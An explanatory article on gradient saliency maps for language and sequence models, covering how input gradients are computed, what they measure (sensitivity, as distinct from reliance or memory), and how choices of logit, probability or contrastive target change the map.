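# Gradient saliency maps for sequence models: what input gradients show about the inputs a neural network uses, and what they do not

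## What could it mean for a neural network to use part of its input?

A gradient saliency map scores each piece of a neural network's input by how strongly a tiny change in that piece would affect one chosen output. Researchers draw such maps mostly to find out which parts of a text or a signal a network used. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) gave the words "Can you stop the dog from" to GPT-2, a language model (a network that predicts the next word of a text), and the model continued with "barking". The word "from" needs a verb ending in "-ing" here, "dog" makes barking likelier than crying, and "stop" makes barking likelier than walking because it suggests an activity that somebody might object to. These explanations are sensible, but any speaker of English could give them without looking at GPT-2. Finding out what happened inside GPT-2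 takes a measurement, and the right measurement depends on what one means by "used".

### From words to numbers

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which in most language models are words or pieces of words. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title. Some networks use single characters as tokens, including those that Madsen (2019), in *Visualizing memorization in RNNs*, trained to guess a whole word from its first letters and the text before it. A neural network computes only with numbers, so each token enters it as an embedding, a vector (an ordered list of numbers) whose values are learned in training. Tokens with related meanings tend to have embeddings that are close together, so "sweet" is closer to "honey" than to "soup".

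At the far end the network produces a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. For a language model that means tens of thousands of logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{a_k}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}$$

Here $a_k$ is the logit of token $k$ and $p_k$ is its probability. If the vocabulary held only "barking", "crying" and "walking", with invented logits of 2, 1 and 0, the powers $e^{a_k}$ would be 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their total, 11.11, gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

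A derivative, or slope, is the rate at which the result of a calculation changes as one of its inputs changes. The derivative of $x^2$ at $x = 3$ is 6, so raising $x$ from 3 to 3.01 raises the square by about 0.06. The gradient of a calculation with many inputs is the list of its derivatives with respect to each input, taken while the others are held fixed. A network computes its output through many simple steps. By the chain rule of calculus, the slope along one route through the network is the product of the slopes of the steps on that route, and the total slope is the sum over all routes. Computers calculate this using backpropagation, which works backwards from the output.

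Embeddings make it possible to compute slopes for text, because a computer can add 0.01 to one number in the embedding of "dog" but can't change the word itself by a small amount. The new vector is very close to the embedding of "dog" and usually doesn't correspond to any word.

### How earlier tokens reach a later output

A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads one token at a time and carries a vector, the hidden state, from each step to the next. In the simplest version, $h_t = f(Wx_t + Uh_{t-1})$, where $x_t$ is the current embedding, $h_{t-1}$ is the previous state, $W$ and $U$ are tables of weights, and $f$ is a function that keeps its output within a fixed range. The first token's contribution to the hundredth output has to pass through 99 such updates. Graves explains in *Supervised Sequence Labelling with Recurrent Neural Networks* that an input's influence therefore decays or blows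 up exponentially, which is called the vanishing gradient problem. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) reduces this problem with a memory cell and three gates. Each gate is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies what passes through it. The input gate controls how much is written to the cell, the output gate controls how much is read from it, and the forget gate controls how much of the old content is kept. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) has no separate cell, and its gates set how much of the hidden state to keep and how much to overwrite.

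A transformer keeps a separate record of every earlier token. Each attention layer computes a query, a key and a value vector at every position. To produce the output at position $t$, the layer takes the dot product of the query at $t$ with the key at each position up to $t$, passes these scores through a softmax, and uses the results as weights to sum the values. *Priming* (Chattopadhyay, Nunez et al., 2026) describes the stored keys and values as an exact memory that grows with the text. Within one layer, the first token can therefore affect the hundredth output directly. But a transformer has many layers, and the vectors that reach the deeper ones already combine information from several positions.

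State space models return to a state of fixed size. Chattopadhyay and colleagues write the state as a table of numbers that follows the rule $S_t = S_{t-1}A_t + v_tB_t$, where $v_t$ comes from the current token, $B_t$ controls how that token enters the state, and $A_t$ controls what happens to the old content. If $A_t$ simply multiplied the state by 0.9 at every step, about 0.5 per cent of a token's contribution would remain after 50 steps. With 0.999, about 95 per cent would remain. Compressing the input this way makes older information fade, but it saves a lot of storage. For models with 1.5 billion weights, *When to Think Fast and Slow?* (2026) lists 25.77 gigabytes of keys and values for a transformer at 128,000 tokens, and 26 megabytes at any length for Mamba-2, a state space model. Hybrid models contain both attention and state space layers, so an early token can reach a late output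 through either kind.

### Gradients for training and gradients for saliency

Most readers who know about gradients in neural networks know the ones used in training. These are derivatives of the loss, a number that grows as the probability of the correct answer falls, with respect to the weights. The training program moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss and repeats this over many examples.

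To make a saliency map, the researcher keeps the weights fixed, picks one output number, such as the logit for "barking", and takes its derivatives with respect to the numbers in the embedding of "dog". These derivatives form a vector called the input gradient, and its length, the gradient norm, is a single nonnegative score for "dog". Graves computes such derivatives with almost the same backward pass as in training, but first sets every output term to zero except the one of interest. An RNN applies the same weights at every step, so the gradient for a weight is a sum over the whole sequence and does not single out any position, while the input gradient has a separate value for each position. Both gradients contain the same products of slopes along the chain of hidden states, so the vanishing gradient problem, first identified in training, also appears in saliency maps as low scores for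 distant tokens.

### Sensitivity, reliance and memory

"Use" can mean three things. Sensitivity is how much a very small change to an input changes the output. Reliance is how much removing the input or replacing it with a realistic alternative changes the output. Memory is the information about an earlier input that remains in the network's internal state, whether or not the output depends on it.

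A car park's payment machine illustrates the difference between sensitivity, reliance and memory. Parking is free for up to two hours and costs a flat £10 beyond that, plus 20 per cent tax, so a driver who has stayed five hours pays £12. The charge is not sensitive to the arrival time, because it would still be £12 if the car had arrived a minute later. But it relies heavily on the arrival time, because a driver who had arrived four hours later would pay nothing. Researchers call this saturation, meaning that the input determined the output even though the slope is zero. The machine also stores the number plate in memory, but the plate does not affect the charge. The charge is sensitive to the tax rate, since one more percentage point would add 10p. Every customer has the same rate, so substituting another customer's rate would change nothing, whereas removing the tax would take £2 off the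 bill. The amount of reliance therefore depends on what replaces the input.

The input gradient measures sensitivity, the term used in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023). Graves warns against inferring more than that from it, and gives the example of recordings that always begin with silence. A network's output can be highly sensitive to the first moment of these recordings, even though that moment provides no useful context.

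Testing whether a network relies on an input requires ablation, which means removing or overwriting the input and running the network again. Yin and Neubig set a token's embedding to zero and record how far the model's output for the predicted word falls. Because this needs an extra run for every erasure, they use the gradient as an approximation that takes less compute. The approximation is exact when the output changes linearly between the original input and its replacement, but a flat charge with a free first two hours is far from linear. The result of ablation may also depend on the replacement. Zeroing "dog" gives the network an input that no English sentence would produce, while replacing it with "baby" gives an ordinary question, so the two tests may disagree about the same word. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey methods for dividing a prediction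 among its inputs and conclude that none is free of assumptions. They want researchers to report these assumptions, including what counts as the absence of an input.

Researchers usually test for memory with a probe, a small classifier trained to recover some property of the text from the network's internal state. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but it may be there by accident, since networks can encode linguistic properties that their task does not require, as *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar and colleagues therefore removed the property from the internal state and measured how the model's behaviour changed. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, states their argument in a form that applies well beyond language: a probe's success is no evidence either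 for or against use. The design of an LSTM allows it to remember an input without using it. While the output gate is shut, the cell can hold the first input intact although the output is not sensitive to it, and that input can affect the output again once the gate opens. In an ordinary RNN, an early token can affect a late output only through the state, so the network has to remember the token to use it then, but may also remember it without using it.

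Memory in this sense concerns the text that the network is currently processing. It differs from memorisation of training data, which *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) defines as the encoding of specific training sequences in a model's weights. A common test for memorisation feeds the model 50 tokens from a training document and compares the next 50 with the original. Even a perfect match doesn't prove memorisation, because a model may produce predictable text that it never saw, so *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) sets its threshold using the probabilities of comparable text from outside the training data. Papers use similar terms for these two kinds of memory. Madsen writes "memorization" for what an RNN retains of the current text. Chattopadhyay and colleagues call the transformer's exact record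 of its current input "eidetic memory", while "eidetic memorization" in *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) refers to the word-for-word reproduction of training data.

A model's input and its weights can supply different answers to the same question. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025) includes an example that asks where the football club Newport County has its headquarters, after a passage that falsely places them in Ankara. A model that answers "Ankara" has used the passage, while one that answers "Newport" has presumably used its weights, though the club's name also suggests that answer. A gradient saliency map scores only input positions, so in either case it gives scores to the words of the passage and cannot show a contribution from the weights.

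### Faithfulness and plausibility

A map of the "barking" sentence that highlighted "dog" would convince most readers, but their agreement would not be evidence about GPT-2. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful to the degree that it reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausible to the degree that it convinces people. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, makes the same distinction and adds utility, which is whether the explanation helps its users reach their goal.

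Utility does not guarantee faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. People would make better decisions with it, because the sensible-looking maps would accompany the correct answers, even though no map would reflect how the model arrived at its output. They therefore want tests of faithfulness to exclude human judgement and human notions of the correct explanation.

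This rule is demanding, and much published work breaks it. For example, one of Yin and Neubig's tests compares maps with English grammar. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", the word "themselves" agrees with "teenagers", so a map scores well if it ranks "teenagers" high. But "were" is plural too, and GPT-2 may have relied on that instead. It is useful to know whether a map matches the grammar, but this test cannot show whether the map identifies the words GPT-2 used.

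As a measure of sensitivity, the gradient norm is faithful by construction, because a derivative measures the response to a very small change. Its faithfulness is doubtful when a reader takes a high score to mean that the model relied on a token, or a low one to mean that the model no longer retained it. Jacovi and Goldberg would not expect a simple yes or no to whether such a reading is faithful, because every explanation simplifies the model and so loses something, which makes a counterexample easy to find. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular range of inputs. A method might be good enough for judging the sentiment of film reviews and still fail at question answering.

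## How is a gradient saliency map computed?

Making a gradient saliency map takes one forward pass and one backward pass through the network. For GPT-2's prediction of "barking" after "Can you stop the dog from", the software looks up each token's embedding and runs the network forward, saving the intermediate results because the gradients depend on them. The researcher then picks one output number, here the logit for "barking" at the last position. The backward pass computes the gradient of that logit with respect to each token's embedding, and the length of each gradient is that token's score. The software then displays the text with each token shaded according to its score.

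Suppose that embeddings had only two numbers, and that the input gradient was (0.3, −0.4) for "dog" and (0.06, 0.08) for "the". The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so "dog" scores 0.5 and "the" scores 0.1. In pseudocode:

```
def saliency_map(network, tokens, target):
    E = network.embed(tokens)            # one row of numbers per token
    logits = network.forward(E)          # forward pass
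    a = logits[last_position, target]    # choose one output number
    G = gradient(a, with_respect_to=E)   # backward pass, weights fixed
    return [length(row) for row in G]    # one score per token
```

Each occurrence of a word has its own row in `E`, so if "dog" appeared twice, each occurrence would get its own score. Software normally starts the backward pass with 1, the derivative of the chosen number with respect to itself. Graves starts it with the output unit's activation instead. This multiplies every score in the map by the same factor, which doesn't matter because Graves compares the derivatives only with each other.

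### Why the length of the gradient measures sensitivity

A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a curved function near a point by a straight one with the same value and slope there. Write $F$ for the chosen output, $x_t$ for the embedding at position $t$, $g_t$ for its input gradient and $\delta$ for a small change to the embedding. With all other embeddings held fixed,

$$F(x_t + \delta) \approx F(x_t) + g_t \cdot \delta$$

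where the dot product $g_t \cdot \delta$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, use this expansion to justify saliency maps for images. If a classifier simply multiplied each pixel by a weight and added up the results, the size of each weight would show how much its pixel mattered. A deep network is not that simple, but near any given image it behaves approximately like such a classifier, with the derivatives as its weights.

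The expansion also explains why the score is a length. A dot product equals the product of the two lengths and the cosine of the angle between the vectors. A cosine is never greater than 1, so for any change of length at most $\varepsilon$,

$$g_t \cdot \delta = \lVert g_t \rVert \, \lVert \delta \rVert \cos\theta \;\le\; \varepsilon \lVert g_t \rVert$$

The two sides are equal when $\delta$ has length $\varepsilon$ and points in the gradient's direction. For small changes, the gradient norm is therefore the largest change in the output per unit of change in the embedding. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) give this proof for language models in *Jacobian Scopes*. It covers any weighted sum of the numbers in the network's final hidden state, including logits.

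In the example, moving the embedding of "dog" by 0.01 in the direction of its gradient means adding (0.006, −0.008), which raises the logit by 0.005. The opposite step lowers it by 0.005. A step of the same length at right angles to the gradient, (0.008, 0.006), leaves the logit unchanged to first order. For "the", the best step of length 0.01 raises the logit by only 0.001.

The same inequality gives the smallest change that produces a given effect. Raising the logit by 0.005 takes a step of at least 0.01 for "dog" and 0.05 for "the". Simonyan and colleagues likewise interpret their maps as showing which pixels need to change least to affect the class score most.

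The gradient norm describes the effect of a small change in the worst-case direction, and most changes of the same size have much less effect. The typical effect (the root mean square) of a change in a random direction is the worst case divided by the square root of the number of entries in the embedding. For an embedding of 2,000 numbers, that is about one forty-fifth of the worst case. The divisor is the same for every token, so the ranking does not change, and "dog" still scores five times as high as "the".

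Neither result applies to large changes in the input. In *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2021) give the same norm as a score for words. They note that the score assumes a linear relationship between input and output, which deep networks don't have. Replacing "dog" with "baby" moves the embedding much further than 0.01, and probably not in the direction of the gradient.

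### Why one backward pass scores every position

A single backward pass gives the derivatives for all the inputs because the paths from the inputs to the output share their later steps. For example, in $a = 3(2x_1 + x_2)^2$ with both inputs equal to 1, the forward pass computes the sum in brackets as 3, its square as 9 and the result as 27. Going backward, the derivative of the result with respect to the square is 3. The square changes 6 times as fast as the sum, so the derivative with respect to the sum is 18. The sum changes twice as fast as $x_1$ and equally fast as $x_2$, so the derivatives with respect to the inputs are 36 and 18. The software computes the derivative with respect to the sum once and uses it for both inputs. It would still compute that derivative only once if the sum had a hundred inputs.

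Programmers call this procedure reverse-mode automatic differentiation, and backpropagation is a special case of it. *A Review of automatic differentiation and its efficient implementation* (2018) explains that each backward pass gives one row of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. A row holds the derivatives of one output with respect to all the inputs, which are the derivatives used in a saliency map. Forward-mode differentiation instead gives one column per pass, the derivatives of all the outputs with respect to one input number. A text of 100 tokens with 2,000 numbers per embedding has 200,000 input numbers, so the same map would take 200,000 forward-mode passes.

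Computing the full Jacobian takes many backward passes, even in reverse mode. Liu and colleagues consider the derivatives of the model's final hidden state, which has as many numbers as an embedding. With 2,000 numbers, the full matrix takes 2,000 backward passes, although each pass covers all the positions in the text. Liu and colleagues therefore choose one weighted sum of these numbers before differentiating, so they need only one pass. Because each output needs its own pass, separate maps for 200 predicted words take 200 backward passes.

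These passes can run in parallel. In an example from the documentation for JAX, a Python library for numerical computing, 128 backward products through a small function took 70.5 milliseconds one after another and 3.46 milliseconds as a batch. Batching reduces waiting time but not the number of rows to compute.

Estimates of the computation needed for one gradient differ somewhat. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) says it is typically two to three times that of evaluating the function, and guaranteed to be at most six times. The JAX documentation gives a multiple of about three, and *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives four to five. None of these multiples grows with the number of inputs, which is what matters for saliency.

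Liu and colleagues measured a faster backward pass than these figures suggest. On a single NVIDIA RTX A4000 graphics card, the backward pass for one translation example took 0.027 seconds and the forward pass 0.069 seconds. They attribute this to computing derivatives for the embeddings but not for the weights. That is probably only part of the explanation, because in a layer that multiplies its input by a table of weights, the derivatives for the input take about as much arithmetic as the forward step. Skipping the weights should therefore make the two passes roughly equal. The forward time may also include some fixed overhead. One timing isn't enough to establish the ratio, but it does show that the computation is quick.

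Memory can be a tighter limit than time. The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, so the software has to store them, and in the worst case the storage grows in proportion to the number of operations. When a network is only making predictions, the software can discard most of these results as it goes.

### The chain rule through a recurrent network

The simplest recurrent network has a state of one number and no squashing function:

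$$h_t = 0.9\,h_{t-1} + x_t$$

The current input $x_t$ enters the state directly, so its derivative is 1. The previous input has passed through one multiplication by 0.9, so its derivative is 0.9. By the chain rule, each further step back adds another factor of 0.9, and an input from $k$ steps ago has a derivative of $0.9^k$. A saliency map for this network would be dark at the latest input and fade steadily towards the beginning. Small changes to the factor make a big difference over long distances:

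| Factor per step | After 1 step | After 20 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.005 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 6.7 | 117 |

The top row shows the vanishing gradient problem, and the bottom row shows the exploding gradient problem. The network in this example is linear, so the map is the same for every input sequence, and the derivatives also give the exact effect of large changes. For example, adding 10 to an input from 50 steps ago changes the current state by about 0.05.

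A realistic recurrent network has many numbers in its state and a squashing function $f$, as in $h_t = f(Wx_t + Uh_{t-1})$. The factor of 0.9 then becomes a Jacobian matrix, and the chain rule multiplies these matrices together:

$$\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_k} = J_t\,J_{t-1}\cdots J_{k+1}, \qquad J_i = D_i U$$

Here $D_i$ is a diagonal matrix of the slopes of $f$ at step $i$. The input gradient for token $k$ is this product multiplied on the left by the derivatives of the chosen output with respect to $h_t$, and on the right by $D_k W$, the derivative of the state at step $k$ with respect to that token's input. The slopes in $D_i$ depend on the text, so in this network different texts give different maps.

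The norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. If every $J_i$ has a norm of at most $\eta$, the product has a norm of at most $\eta^{t-k}$, which shrinks exponentially with distance when $\eta$ is below 1. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, use this argument to explain why training gradients vanish. They state the condition in terms of the largest eigenvalue of the recurrent weights, but bounding each Jacobian in the proof requires the norm, which can be larger. The bound also depends on the slope of $f$, which is at most 1 for tanh and at most a quarter for the sigmoid. With a sigmoid and weights $U$ that never lengthen a vector, ten steps shrink a gradient to less than a millionth of its size.

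A norm above 1 makes growth possible but doesn't guarantee it, because one matrix may shrink the directions that another has stretched. *Time-Scale Coupling Between States and Parameters in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) derives the Jacobians for gated recurrent networks, where the gates change the factors in the product. In an LSTM's memory cell, the direct route from one step to the next multiplies the gradient by the forget gate. A gate held at 0.99 preserves about 60 per cent of the gradient over 50 steps. In a transformer, the product runs over layers rather than time steps.

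With a squashing function, changing an earlier state can have a large effect on a later one even when the gradient vanishes. Pascanu and colleagues describe a state with a vanishing gradient as close to settling on an attractor, a value that the network approaches from anywhere in the neighbourhood. A small change to the earlier state then makes no difference to where the network ends up, but a larger change may push it into the neighbourhood of a different attractor, making the later state quite different.

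### From class probabilities to word embeddings

Gradients were used to explain individual predictions before the current generation of neural networks. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) defined the explanation of a prediction as the gradient of a class probability at that data point. One of their examples classifies iris flowers by petal and sepal measurements. The classifier, which goes by the most similar flowers in the training data, has no useful slope, so they fitted a smooth approximation and differentiated that. The gradients indicated that smaller petals distinguish *Iris setosa* from *Iris versicolor*, and larger petals distinguish *Iris virginica* from *Iris versicolor*. This contrast depends on the signs of the derivatives, which a gradient norm discards. Losing the signs matters less for text, because a single number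 in an embedding usually has no meaning comparable to petal length.

Graves extended the Jacobian to sequences by recording the time step of each output and input, and called the result the sequential Jacobian. Its four indices specify the output, the output's time step, the input variable, and the input's time step. Fixing the output and its time step leaves a slice that shows how sensitive that output is to each input variable at each time step. A gradient saliency map is such a slice, with the derivatives at each position combined into one score.

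Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to deep image classifiers and called the result a class saliency map. For a colour image, they gave each pixel the largest absolute derivative among its colour channels rather than the length of the gradient vector. They also tested whether the maps could locate objects, using a network trained only on image labels. With five guesses per image, the method failed on 46.4 per cent of the test images in a 2013 challenge, while the winning system, which was trained on object positions, failed on 29.9 per cent. This result is impressive without position training, but it is weak evidence of faithfulness. The procedure used the map only as a starting point and then extended the region by colour, and a network may recognise an object partly by its background.

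*Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2015) applied the idea to word embeddings. It showed each word as a row of 60 cells rather than a single score, with each cell giving the absolute derivative with respect to one number in the word's embedding. For "I hate the movie", the values for "hate" were high in a simple recurrent network, an LSTM and a bidirectional LSTM (which reads the text in both directions). In the bidirectional LSTM, the values for the other words were close to zero. The paper defines the score as a derivative of the class score but describes the plotted values as derivatives of the loss, and the two can rank words differently. Madsen later used the derivative of the desired word's logit and reduced it to a single magnitude for each input character.

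One of Li and colleagues' examples already showed how such a map can mislead. For "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", the simple recurrent network's map highlighted only the second clause, as if the gradient from the first had vanished. Yet the network classified the full sentence as very negative and confidently classified "though the plot is interesting" alone as positive. The first clause had therefore changed the classification despite its low scores.

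## Which choices of output, norm and scale change the map?

Two researchers can produce different gradient maps for the same prediction of the same network. One may differentiate the logit for "barking" and the other its probability. They may also differ in how they turn each gradient into a single score, how they scale the scores for display and, in many cases, how they combine the scores of several tokens.

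### Why the gradient of a single logit is ambiguous

The softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to the invented logits of 2, 1 and 0 for "barking", "crying" and "walking" gives 7, 6 and 5, and the probabilities are still 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The added amount can even vary with the input, as long as every logit receives the same amount. If $g$ is that amount, then

$$\frac{e^{a_k+g}}{\sum_j e^{a_j+g}} = \frac{e^{g}\,e^{a_k}}{e^{g}\sum_j e^{a_j}} = p_k$$

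But the gradient of each logit changes from $\nabla a_k$ to $\nabla a_k + \nabla g$. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) conclude in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that the gradient of a logit can take any form while the network's predictions stay the same.

Suppose again that the gradient of the "barking" logit is (0.3, −0.4) for "dog" and (0.06, 0.08) for "the", which gives scores of 0.5 and 0.1. A second network computes the same logits and then adds a function $g$ of the input to all of them, so it assigns the same probabilities as the first network to every continuation of every text. If the gradient of $g$ is (−0.3, 0.4) for "dog" and (0.54, 0.72) for "the", the gradient of the second network's "barking" logit is (0, 0) for "dog" and (0.6, 0.8) for "the". The scores are now 0 for "dog" and 1 for "the".

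The last layer of a language model can include such a function. It computes the logits as $Wy$, where $y$ is the final hidden state and $W$ has one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. Adding the same vector $u$ to every row adds $u \cdot y$ to every logit. The training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it is the same for every $u$. The starting weights and any penalty on large weights determine $u$ instead.

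In practice, logit maps of ordinary image classifiers look far from arbitrary, and Srinivas and Fleuret propose an explanation. If $e^{a_k}$ were proportional to how common an image is within class $k$, the gradient of the logit would show which changes make the image more typical of the class. To test this, they trained several versions of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Extra training terms pulled one version's logits towards this proportionality, pushed another's away from it, and penalised large gradients in a third. They then replaced the pixels that each map ranked lowest with the image's average value and measured the remaining accuracy.

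Maps from the network pulled towards the interpretation and from the one with penalised gradients did best, and maps from the network pushed away did worst. The better maps also identified pixels unimportant to the standard network better than that network's own gradients did. This suggests that a good-looking map may depend heavily on the typical appearance of the class, which is a problem for anyone who wants a map to describe one particular network. However, the evidence comes from small images, and the extra training terms also make a network smoother, which may explain part of the improvement.

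Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients for interpretation. They also recommend that ablation tests record the change in probability or accuracy, because removing an input also changes $g$, which affects the fall in a logit. More generally, Sarpong and Commey note in their survey that people can alter a model so that its gradient maps are misleading while its predictions hardly change.

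### Log-probabilities and weighted contrasts

The logarithm of a probability is $\log p_k = a_k - \log \sum_j e^{a_j}$, and its gradient is

$$\nabla \log p_k = \nabla a_k - \sum_j p_j \nabla a_j$$

A shared function $g$ adds $\nabla g$ to the first term. It also adds $\nabla g$ to the sum, because the probabilities total 1, and so it cancels. Collecting the terms for token $k$ gives a more informative form:

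$$\nabla \log p_k = (1-p_k)\Big(\nabla a_k - \sum_{j \neq k} \alpha_j \nabla a_j\Big), \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{p_j}{1-p_k}$$

The large bracket contains the gradient of the chosen logit minus a weighted average of its rivals' gradients. For "barking", "crying" makes up 73 per cent of that average and "walking" 27 per cent. Wang and Wang (2022) proposed this weighted contrast for image classifiers in *Why Not Other Classes?*. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated their experiments in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*. One experiment changed the pixels of photographs very slightly in the directions given by the gradients. Following the plain logit gradient raised the logit, while following the weighted contrast raised the probability and the accuracy. Eriksson and colleagues point out that this is expected, but it shows that a class's logit can rise without the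 class becoming more probable.

The factor $1-p_k$ shrinks the gradient as the token's probability $p_k$ approaches 1. If the logit for "barking" were 10 instead of 2, its probability would be 0.9998 and the factor would fall from 0.33 to 0.00017. If the logits' own gradients and the relative probabilities of the other tokens stayed the same, every score in the map would be about 2,000 times smaller. The gradient of the probability itself has a further factor of $p_k$, so it also shrinks as $p_k$ approaches 0. The softmax alone causes this shrinkage, so it doesn't affect the gradients of logits, although saturation inside the network can shrink those too.

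Because all positions share these factors, the probability, its logarithm, the loss $-\log p_k$ and the weighted contrast all rank the tokens within one map in the same order, but the plain logit may rank them differently. Srinivas and Fleuret warn, however, that when the loss gradient is close to zero, noise left over from training can easily dominate it.

The difference between a logit map and a weighted contrast matters most when more than one class has a substantial probability. Eriksson and colleagues compared the two on bird photographs using Grad-CAM, a related method that differentiates with respect to an internal layer. When the second most likely species had a probability below 0.1, the regions that supported the top species were on average very similar in the two maps. They attribute this partly to the other species' gradients cancelling each other out, and partly to the top species'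 logit having a gradient three to four times as large as the others.

### Why this word and not that one

Yin and Neubig compare the predicted token with a single alternative, which they call the foil. Their contrastive gradient norm for the token at position $t$ is

$$S^*_t = \big\lVert \nabla_{x_t}(a_k - a_f) \big\rVert_1$$

where $a_k$ is the logit of the predicted token, $a_f$ is the logit of the foil, and the subscript 1 means the sum of the absolute values of the entries. (Their definition allows other outputs in place of logits.) Any shared function $g$ cancels in the subtraction. The difference also equals $\log(p_k/p_f)$, so it depends only on the model's predictions, and the softmax doesn't flatten it when the model is nearly certain. It costs no more than an ordinary map, since software can subtract the logits first and then run one backward pass.

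Subtracting the gradients removes what the two words have in common. Suppose the gradient for "from" is (2, 0) for the "barking" logit and (1.9, 0.1) for the "crying" logit, because both words have the "-ing" ending that "from" calls for. Suppose the gradients for "dog" are (0.3, −0.4) and (−0.2, 0.1). In a map for "barking" alone, "from" scores 2 and "dog" scores 0.7. In the contrastive map, "from" scores 0.2 and "dog" scores 1. These numbers are invented, but Yin and Neubig found that ordinary methods such as gradient times input often give the highest score to the word just before the prediction.

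A contrastive map depends on the foil, the word the target is compared with. Yin and Neubig studied this in GPT-2 by comparing frequent target words with 10,000 foils each in 500 sentences, then grouping the foils whose maps were similar. For the target "he", one group consisted of "she", "her", "hers" and similar words. For "man", one group consisted of nouns for inanimate things, such as "fruit", "ship" and "glass". A contrastive map is therefore narrower in scope than a map for one word, and a reader has to know the foil to interpret it. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* compares "has" and "have" to isolate the choice between singular and plural.

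A contrastive gradient norm also doesn't show whether an input favours the predicted word or the foil. Swapping the two words reverses the sign of every derivative but leaves every norm the same, so the map for "barking" rather than "crying" is identical to the one for "crying" rather than "barking". A high score for "dog" means only that small changes to its embedding can shift the balance between the two words. Yin and Neubig left gradient norms out of their test with human readers partly for this reason.

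Subtracting two finished maps is a different calculation. *Inseq* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2023) presents software for explaining generated text that can do this, and uses it to compare the scores of a Turkish sentence when a translation model renders its gender-neutral pronoun as "she" and as "he". The difference between two norms has a sign, but it can miss a contrast. If a word's gradient is (3, −4) for one output and (−3, 4) for the other, both norms are 5 and their difference is 0. Subtracting the gradients first gives (6, −8), which has a length of 10. The software can also take the gradient of the difference between two probabilities. A shared $g$ doesn't affect this gradient either, but unlike the gradient of the difference between two logits, it shrinks towards zero when one token is almost certain.

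### Scores for the whole prediction

Sometimes no single word deserves to be the target. When a language model continues a series of numbers, it may spread its prediction over about 20 neighbouring values, and a map for "84" would then explain only one of many plausible answers. For such cases, Liu and colleagues define scores that don't need a target word. All of them have the form

$$\text{score}_t = \lVert v^\top J_t \rVert_2, \qquad J_t = \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_t}$$

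where $y$ is the final hidden state and $v$ is a direction in the space of hidden states. If $v$ is the row of $W$ for the target token, the score is the ordinary gradient norm of its logit, which they call the Semantic Scope.

Their Fisher Scope concerns changes to the whole set of probabilities. A standard measure of such a change is the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and positive otherwise. It is at its minimum when the input has not changed, so its slope there is zero and its gradient map would be blank. Liu and colleagues therefore use its curvature. A small change $\delta y$ in the final state produces a KL divergence of about $\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta y^\top F\, \delta y$, with

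$$F = W^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)W$$

where $p$ is the vector of probabilities and $\mathrm{diag}(p)$ is the matrix with these probabilities on its diagonal. The Fisher Scope sets $v = u_1$, the direction of length 1 in which a step changes the probabilities most (the leading eigenvector of $F$). Software can find $u_1$ after the forward pass and then needs only one backward pass.

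Adding the same vector to every row of $W$ leaves $F$ unchanged, so the Fisher Scope avoids that ambiguity. But it considers only one direction, $u_1$, so a token that acts mainly through other directions could score low. In tests on a small LLaMA model, $u_1$ accounted on average for about 37 per cent of the total sensitivity, and the top ten directions together for about 65 per cent.

The Temperature Scope sets $v = \hat y = y/\lVert y \rVert$ and measures how strongly each token affects the length of the final state. The logits equal $\lVert y \rVert$ times $W\hat y$, so lengthening $y$ without changing its direction multiplies all the logits by the same factor. For example, doubling the logits from 2, 1 and 0 to 4, 2 and 0 raises the probability of "barking" from 0.67 to 0.87. Length therefore controls how confident the prediction is. Liu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed direction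 of $y$, a longer state always has lower entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty.

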